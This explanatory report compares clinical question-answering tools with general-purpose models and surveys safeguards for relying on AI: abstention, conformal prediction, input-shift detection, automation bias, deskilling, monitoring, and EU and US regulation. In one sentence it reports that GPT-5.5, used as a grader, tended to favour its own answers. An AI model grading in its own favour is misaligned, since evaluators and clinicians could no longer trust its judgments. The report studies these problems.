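These ratings come from physicians who saw the answers without their citations, so they judged source quality from the text alone. A second group saw the citations too, and OpenEvidence's win difference on source quality rose to 59.3 points. However, distinctive citations might also have revealed which tool wrote the answer. Physicians took a median of about two minutes per comparison, which is seldom enough time to look up a disputed fact.

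### Why the results differ

In each study, the real clinical questions came from users of the kind of product that performed best. Doctors may take different problems to a chatbot than to a medical search tool, and OpenEvidence's developers have tuned it for the questions its own users ask. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher on the first study, also pointed to the length of the questions. The NYU queries were short and those in the second study far longer, according to Palmer (2026), in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?*. Length may matter less than that suggests, because the 20 randomly chosen questions that Feng and colleagues print are all single sentences or phrases.

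The source of the questions can't be the whole explanation, because both studies also used questions from HealthBench. OpenEvidence was far behind on these in the first study but ahead in the second, with a win difference on accuracy of 14.1 points (3.3 to 25.3). The grading could explain this reversal, since language models scored the HealthBench answers in the first study and physicians compared them in the second. But grading by language models doesn't necessarily put OpenEvidence last. When Feng and colleagues had three language models repeat the physicians' comparisons on the OpenEvidence questions, the models generally agreed on which system was best, although GPT-5.5 tended to favour its own answers.

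The first study's graders used fixed scoring guides instead of comparing two answers. In the 2025 preprint, which used a single OpenAI model as its grader, OpenEvidence scored 74.3 on HealthBench and UpToDate scored 75.2. In the final study they scored 62.6 and 61.3, apparently for the same answers. The clinical tools scored below the general-purpose models both times, but such scores evidently depend heavily on how the answers are graded.

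Model versions also differed. In the first study, OpenEvidence's exam and HealthBench answers date from September 2025, and those of the general-purpose models from February 2026. For the clinical queries, the researchers collected new answers from the clinical tools in February, so the delay doesn't explain that result. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies and was ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other, so newer general-purpose models don't explain the reversal either. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June.

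How the researchers accessed the tools may also have affected the results. In the first study, they had to type each question into the clinical tools' websites, while software sent the questions directly to the general-purpose models. In the second, software sent the questions to all four systems. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues tested some medical products both ways in *First, do NOHARM* (2025, updated July 2026). The products always scored lower when the questions were typed, though the tests took place on different dates.

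Longer answers did better in the second study. OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was 35.9 points when its answer was longer and 17.2 points when it was shorter. The three general-purpose models were slightly ahead when their answers were longer and 21 to 26 points behind when they were shorter. Answer length partly explains GPT-5.5's poor result, since its answer was shorter in 83% of comparisons, but it doesn't account for OpenEvidence's lead.

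Contamination is a greater concern for the first study. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so general-purpose models may have trained on the questions and answers. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, said his company had chosen not to train on them. HealthBench may also favour GPT-5.2, since OpenAI made both. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini by almost nine points on HealthBench but was behind it on the other two tests. Neither problem affects the private NYU queries, on which the general-purpose models also led.

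### OpenEvidence's role and its allegation

Palmer reports that OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison three days after the first study appeared. The company supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 1.2% completed the evaluation. The respondents may not be typical, and physicians with OpenEvidence accounts took part at a higher rate (1.6%) than those without (1.0%).

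OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy was 33.8 points among physicians with accounts and 22.6 points among those without, which is still substantial. None of the researchers worked for the company. They planned the statistics in advance, analysed the ratings without knowing which system was which, and published every question, answer and rating. The company controlled recruitment, which is a reason for caution, but nothing in the published results suggests that this created the lead.

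OpenEvidence called for the first study's retraction and a public apology, according to Spichak (2026) in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. The company alleged on X that the researchers had wanted access to its system to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests as its institution and the journal required. The 2025 preprint lists, among other interests, Oermann's consulting for Google, whose Gemini came first in two of the three tests.

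Even if the allegation were true, it would not explain why twelve physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer all preferred the general-purpose models. The choice of queries is easier to influence than blinded judgments, and outsiders can't check whether it was fair because the team published its scoring guide and sample queries but not the full set. UpToDate's owner similarly complained about the small sample and said the study lacked a rigorous clinical standard.

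### A third comparison, based on harm

Wu and colleagues based 100 test cases on written requests for advice that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, rather than on either product's own questions. They then made ten variants of each case by changing details that should not affect the advice. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. An automated grader checked which of these actions each system recommended.

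The four clinical tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health, made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for general-purpose models. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. The differences among the four clinical tools were not statistically significant. UpToDate does not appear in the results.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a necessary test. This is another reversal from the first study, in which the graders' notes had suggested that OpenEvidence was especially prone to omissions. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, which favours tools that state every action explicitly. When the researchers added a prompt asking for complete advice, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical tools got worse, but the clinical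 tools stayed ahead as a group. Their scores also fell less when irrelevant details of a case changed.

This comparison seems the most neutral of the three, and it supports the second study's result more than the first's. It covers outpatient problems that were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so the ranking could differ for a quick question on a ward.

All the general-purpose models in the June studies now have successors. The July version of NOHARM included two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, but such comparisons soon become outdated. None of the three comparisons measured patient outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that there is "insufficient evidence" that any of these systems improves them.

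### The case for specialising

A developer with one goal can devote a network's capacity, training data and testing to that goal. Devoting capacity to one goal matters most for small networks, which have little to spare for unrelated skills. The developer can collect training data from the setting where people will use the system and label it for the exact decisions the system has to make. Testing can focus on the most harmful errors, such as leaving out a needed medical test in a consultation. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, has to weigh an improvement in medical answers against coding, translation and the model's other tasks.

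Cost is often the strongest practical reason for using a specialised model. In a Cambridge study, small specialised models classified regulatory text better than a large model did, at one eightieth of the cost. Classification suits small models well because the possible answers are fixed in advance, so a developer can collect labelled examples of each and measure the errors.

Google's MedGemma models apply the same idea to medicine. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that they beat much larger general-purpose models on some medical image tasks. The smallest needed about one five-hundredth as much computing as the most compute-intensive model in the comparison. The MedGemma models also lost little on general tests, so specialising doesn't always destroy other skills as it did in Goedel-Prover.

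OpenEvidence is a different kind of specialised system, and its results don't show that a small medical model would beat a large general one. Feng and colleagues attribute its lead to engineering and customisation for a particular group of users. They gave the general-purpose models little instruction on how to answer doctors, and better prompts might have narrowed the gap.

### The case for breadth

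Real questions often combine several fields. A doctor may want help adjusting a dose for a patient's weight, checking it against another drug and explaining the result in Turkish. A model trained only on medical text may handle the first two steps and fail at the third. Broad training also covers more of the unusual situations missing from specialist training data. For example, the image detectors that performed best on images from new generators were simple classifiers built on broad vision models.

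Ghassemi said that general models, once large and complex enough to take in data from specialist fields, often outperform smaller models built for one purpose. Vishwanath and colleagues add that general models benefit from larger training datasets and more frequent updates. During peer review, the team agreed that this advantage may not last if making models larger brings smaller gains.

*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general-purpose ones on questions about HIV, though MedGemma's 27-billion-parameter version often came second. It suggests that narrow training text and forgetting may have held the medical models back. But the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't prove that medical training failed to help.

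A developer can combine the two approaches by keeping a broad model and specialising the documents, instructions and tests around it. A better general-purpose model can then improve the specialised product, provided the developer checks that the search and instructions still work with it. Doctors can also use both. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers behind NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose, but a general-purpose model when he wants a second opinion on a difficult case.

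## Safeguards for relying on a specialised system

Doctors, editors, judges and officials often have to act on a system's output before anyone knows whether it is right. Their institutions can let the system pass doubtful cases to a person, have staff review its answers, test it on local data, monitor it in use, or limit what staff may use it for. Safeguards that rely on the system's own confidence, like its test score, are usually reliable only while new cases resemble the old ones. Local tests and limits on use depend less on that similarity, but they take staff time and require someone to know which conditions are risky.

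### Letting the system decline a case

Abstention means that a system declines to answer and passes the case to a person or another system. Usually the system calculates a confidence score for each answer, such as the probability a network gives to its chosen label, and answers only if the score reaches a threshold. *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits Chow with the early analysis of the trade-off between errors and rejected cases.

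Suppose a system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, an error rate of 10%. If the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores contain 60 of the errors, passing those cases to people leaves the system with 40 errors in 800 answers, or 5%. If the people get 10% of their 200 cases wrong, they add 20 errors, and the whole process makes 60 errors in 1,000 cases, or 6%. If the same people would have made 80 errors handling all 1,000 cases themselves, the combination makes fewer errors than either the people or the system alone.

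Now suppose the system moves to a hospital where its confidence no longer tracks its errors. The 200 least confident cases then contain only about 20 of the 100 errors, so 80 remain in 800 answers and the error rate stays at 10%. A shift often increases the number of errors too. If there were 250 errors, spread evenly across the cases, a quarter of the system's answers would be wrong. Staff would still receive 200 cases, so they could not detect the change from their workload.

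Developers can choose the threshold to give a statistical guarantee on the error rate. *ShiftGuard* describes a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv that counts errors among the accepted test cases and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If a system made 40 errors in 800 answers at a threshold fixed in advance, developers could say with 95% confidence that its true error rate on accepted cases is at most about 6.5%. The guarantee applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the test cases.

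*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested abstention on data that differed from the training data, including cancer-detection images from a hospital system not seen in training. As the difference grew, accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking of the cases would have achieved, and abstention "no longer isolates easy inputs". A common correction adjusts the scores so that, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. This made the scores more accurate but did not close the gap, because it does little to change which cases rank last. Combining several separately trained networks improved the ranking.

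A system's confidence may also stay about the same when context is missing. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos, then removed two thirds of the frames. The model's confidence changed only modestly. Its more confident answers were still more reliable both with all the frames and with a third of them, but a confidence threshold chosen for full videos could accept answers that the remaining frames don't support.

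*Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no method can guarantee accuracy under every possible shift in the data unless it makes assumptions about the shift or is allowed to abstain. With unlabelled examples from the new setting, a system can in principle keep its errors there low while abstaining on few familiar cases. But in a very different hospital, it might have to abstain on nearly all cases and refer them to people. A surge of referrals can overwhelm those people, as it did Waymo's remote staff during the blackout.

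### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. A model might answer "pneumonia" for one X-ray and "pneumonia or heart failure" for another. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct answer, say 90%, and the method guarantees at least that rate under one condition.

The developer takes n labelled cases that played no part in training. Each gets a score s(x, y), which is high when the model gives the correct answer y a low probability for the input x. If α is the permitted failure rate, q is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are in ascending order. The set for a new input x is

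C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

and the guarantee is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

With 99 cases and an α of 0.1, q is the 90th lowest score. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that the 99 old cases and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order, the new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore falls within the lowest 90 with 90% probability. This holds even for a poor model, though the sets will be larger.

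Exchangeability fails when the new cases come from a different distribution. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes such violations as "all too common" and states that the sets can then miss their target coverage. Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) states that it does not extend to subgroups. For example, the sets might contain the right answer for 95% of patients with common diseases, who make up 90% of the total, but for only 45% of patients with rare ones. The overall rate would be 90%, which meets a 90% guarantee, but it would fall to 70% in a specialist clinic where half the patients have rare diseases.

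*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that conformal prediction's guarantee held on familiar test images but failed when the kind of image changed, and also when only the frequency of each diagnosis changed.

Prediction sets can fail badly on data from a new source. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested models that predict chronic kidney disease, using sets meant to contain the correct answer 90% of the time. The sets did so up to 97% of the time on data like those used to set up the method, but only 22% to 25% of the time on records from a different source. For two of the models, at least 99% of the sets on the new records contained a single answer, so a doctor would have received a definite prediction that was wrong for about three patients in four.

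The study recommends monitoring this rate because a fall from 97% to 22% is a clear warning. However, staff can calculate the rate only once they know the correct answers. For a disease that takes years to develop, the warning could come too late for many patients.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is meant to warn sooner by checking the input itself. One common design measures how far a new input's internal representation lies from those of the training examples, and flags the input if the distance is too large. A standard test sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass, so a lower score is better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses this measure.

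Most alarms may be false even if the detector does fairly well on this test. Suppose that a hospital processes 1,000 scans a day, 20 of them from a new machine, and that the detector misses 40% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. Staff would have to examine 61 flagged scans, 49 of them false alarms, and the detector would still miss eight scans from the new machine.

A system may also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) makes a broad objection to such methods. A hospital wants to know whether to trust the diagnosis, while the detector measures how unusual the scan is. In the concrete study, for example, the measured distance did not account for which shift caused the larger errors.

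*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) measured the same problem in eight supply-chain tasks spanning the disruption of early 2020. Standard tests for distribution shift flagged all eight. The share of prediction sets containing the right answer fell by less than 1% in some tasks and by more than 70% in others. The strength of the shift the tests detected was almost unrelated to the size of this drop, with correlations of at most 0.19. An operator who switched off every flagged model would have lost some that still worked.

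A different measure did better. It is the share of a model's total reliance on its inputs that falls on the most important one, and developers can calculate it before release. Across 16 tasks in nine fields, models that relied more on one input tended to fail more severely, with a rank correlation of 0.85. A plausible reason is that such a model has nothing else to rely on when the meaning of that input changes. The study is observational and small, but a buyer could reasonably ask a supplier for its model's figure.

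Checking inputs also cannot reveal a pure concept shift, such as the change in what Kenyans meant by "tugeges". A detector tuned on some kinds of unfamiliar input may miss others, much as KataGo's defences failed against new variations of the ring attack.

### When people receive wrong advice

People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. A person who checks every answer may therefore miss some of the system's errors, even though they can use knowledge that the system lacks.

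*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a randomised experiment in which readers of mammograms received software suggestions, some of them deliberately wrong. With correct suggestions, the readers chose the right category about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among moderately experienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced readers. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. Because the experiment compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with no advice, the drop in accuracy includes both the loss of useful help and the harm of being misled.

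*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's answers before and after they received correct or incorrect AI feedback on X-rays. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. For students, the changes were +13.0 and −9.6 points. The drop may be smaller than in the earlier experiment partly because these participants had already given their own answer. The tasks and readers also differed, so comparing the two experiments can't show how much answering first matters.

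These results make it possible to estimate how much a shift would reduce the benefit of advice. If the system is right in a share p of cases, and the effects of right and wrong feedback stay the same, the average change in accuracy is

13.4p − 4.8(1 − p)

A system that is right 90% of the time would raise accuracy by 11.6 points, and one that is right half the time would raise it by 4.3. The benefit disappears when the system is right less than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. So advice can improve average accuracy even after a serious shift. But the average counts every error equally. On examinations that showed disease, students were 3.4 points less accurate after the feedback, counting right and wrong feedback together.

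Warnings, training and explanations don't reliably prevent automation bias. The review of imaging tools reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed incorrect advice even when told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians who had been trained in how AI works. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. It also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

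People can also make the opposite mistake, so adding a person to a better system does not automatically improve the result. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

People and software have done better together when each supplies something the other lacks. In a trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, software that highlights suspicious growths on the live video raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor was still needed to steer the instrument and remove growths, which the software can't do.

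A larger trial supports combining AI with human readers in breast screening, although it did not test software alone. Among 105,934 women in Sweden, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each scan. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, which suggests that it did not find the extra cancers by missing others. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

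### Whether skills decline with use

If staff lose practice, they will be less able to take over when the system abstains or fails. Two colonoscopy studies measured how well doctors performed without AI after using it. In the table, the Polish figures show how often doctors found an adenoma, and the Norwegian figures show how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before using AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
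|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The Polish study covered 19 doctors at four centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* explains that the study compared 795 unassisted examinations from before the centres introduced AI with 648 from afterwards. Other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop.

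Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in Norway and found no decline after the software was removed. The inexperienced doctors' final rate of 36.3% was higher than their starting rate, but the two were not distinguishable after adjustment for differences between patients.

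The Norwegian result makes a general loss of skill as large as the Polish drop less likely. The Polish drop corresponds to a fall of about 27% in the odds of finding an adenoma. For experienced doctors in Norway, the statistical range for the change in odds ran from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12%. But the Norwegian measure, unlike the Polish one, leaves out growths smaller than 5 millimetres, and in Repici's trial much of the software's benefit came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less. A doctor could get worse at spotting the smallest adenomas without any change in the Norwegian measure. Until there is better evidence, a hospital can check for itself by having doctors do some examinations without the software and comparing the results over time.

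### Testing on local data

Local validation is external validation on the institution's own cases. It lets the institution measure the system's performance directly instead of judging whether its cases resemble the developer's. A hospital can run a tool for several months, hiding its scores from staff as Mass General Brigham did, and compare the scores with what later happened to the patients. The revised sepsis model needed different thresholds in different hospitals, so each hospital should choose its own threshold using one part of its data and check the result on another.

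The main obstacle is getting enough cases. If 4% of patients develop sepsis, a hospital needs 2,500 patients to get 100 cases. If the tool catches 60 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 50% to 70%. Measuring performance separately for each ward or patient group takes several times as many patients, so small hospitals may have to pool their results with similar ones.

A newsroom can test an image detector on photographs whose origin it knows, after resizing and compressing them as its suppliers do. It should include altered photographs as well as fully generated ones, since the detectors that were best at spotting one kind did poorly on the other. A court has a harder task because it usually has to judge one item and can't average over many. It can ask whether anyone has tested the tool on recordings of the same type and quality as the one in evidence, how often the tool was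 wrong on them, and whether other evidence, such as the original file, supports the result.

### Monitoring after deployment

A successful local test shows how a tool performed during the test period, but new equipment, a change in the patients or a software update can make the result out of date. Monitoring the inputs and the number of alerts takes little time or effort. However, as the supply-chain tasks showed, staff cannot tell from a change in the data how much harm it has done, so someone also has to check a sample of the tool's answers against the correct ones.

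Suppose an agency checks 100 randomly chosen decisions a week, and the system's normal error rate is 5%. If the agency investigates whenever it finds ten or more errors, chance alone will trigger an investigation about once every 35 weeks. If the error rate doubles to 10%, the agency has a 55% chance of noticing in the first week and about an 80% chance of noticing within two weeks. The sample must include cases that the system did not flag, because a newsroom that reviews only pictures flagged as fake, for example, will never learn how many fakes it published.

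Monitoring should also cover the staff who use the system. Sánchez recommends measuring clinicians' performance with and without assistance, because an accurate model may not improve their decisions. An institution can also include cases in training exercises where the system's advice is known to be wrong, and measure how often staff reject it. It should record whether alerts arrive early enough to affect care, since many sepsis alerts come after treatment has begun.

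### Limiting what the system may do

An organisation can restrict how a system is used even if the system can't detect its own errors. A hospital could use a sepsis tool on general wards but not in intensive care, where the revised Epic model was less accurate. A newsroom could let editors treat a detector's result as a reason to investigate a picture, but not as the only reason to publish or reject it. *Learning When to Stop* surveys theoretical work, including an approach that lets a method reject an entire new setting instead of judging each case. The practical equivalent is to keep a tool switched off at a new site until it has passed a local test.

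It can be reasonable to let a system work alone if its use is limited narrowly enough. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens for eye disease without a specialist checking each result. Among 900 people with diabetes, it correctly identified 87.2% of those with the disease and 90.7% of those without it, which met the targets set in advance for the US regulator. The result supports using the software to screen people with diabetes, but provides little evidence of how well it would work for other eye diseases or other groups of patients.

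Limits on use work only for conditions that someone can identify beforehand. Staff can see which ward a patient is in, but not whether a photograph comes from an image generator released last week. Limits also remove any benefit the system would have had in the excluded cases, so an institution should review them as it collects local evidence.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act makes several of these safeguards compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. Developers must make these systems appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life, and must state in the instructions the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. They must also design the systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, override an answer and stop the system. Organisations that use them must follow the instructions,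 assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor how the system performs.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding on public benefits and helping judges interpret facts and law. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, including many medical devices. A detector that a newsroom uses to check photographs would not normally count as high-risk.

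Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. This leaves a gap, because a distribution shift can make an old system unreliable without any change to its design. However, developers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give developers an accepted way to show they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest. The Act also requires organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the 2026 amendment softened this duty. The experiments on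 automation bias suggest such training is not enough by itself.

### US rules on planned changes to medical software

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This could delay the retraining that an AI system needs after a shift. A law passed in December 2022 therefore allows the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can make those changes without applying again.

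The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out a three-part plan in which the manufacturer describes specific changes, explains how it will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. A company that expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner could plan to retrain its software on images from that scanner and release the new version only if it reached a stated accuracy. Test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, so that each update is validated externally.

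A manufacturer that departs from its plan will probably need new authorisation, and selling the changed device without it can be illegal. The plan makes it easier to respond to a shift that the company foresaw, but does not oblige it to retrain the system or make any other planned change. The guidance also recommends telling users that updates may change how the device performs, and a hospital that receives such an update has good reason to repeat its local test. The FDA issued the current version, which has the same three parts, in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, unlike the law behind it.

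The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been in draft since January 2025. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency has made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 and also plans draft guidance on generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.
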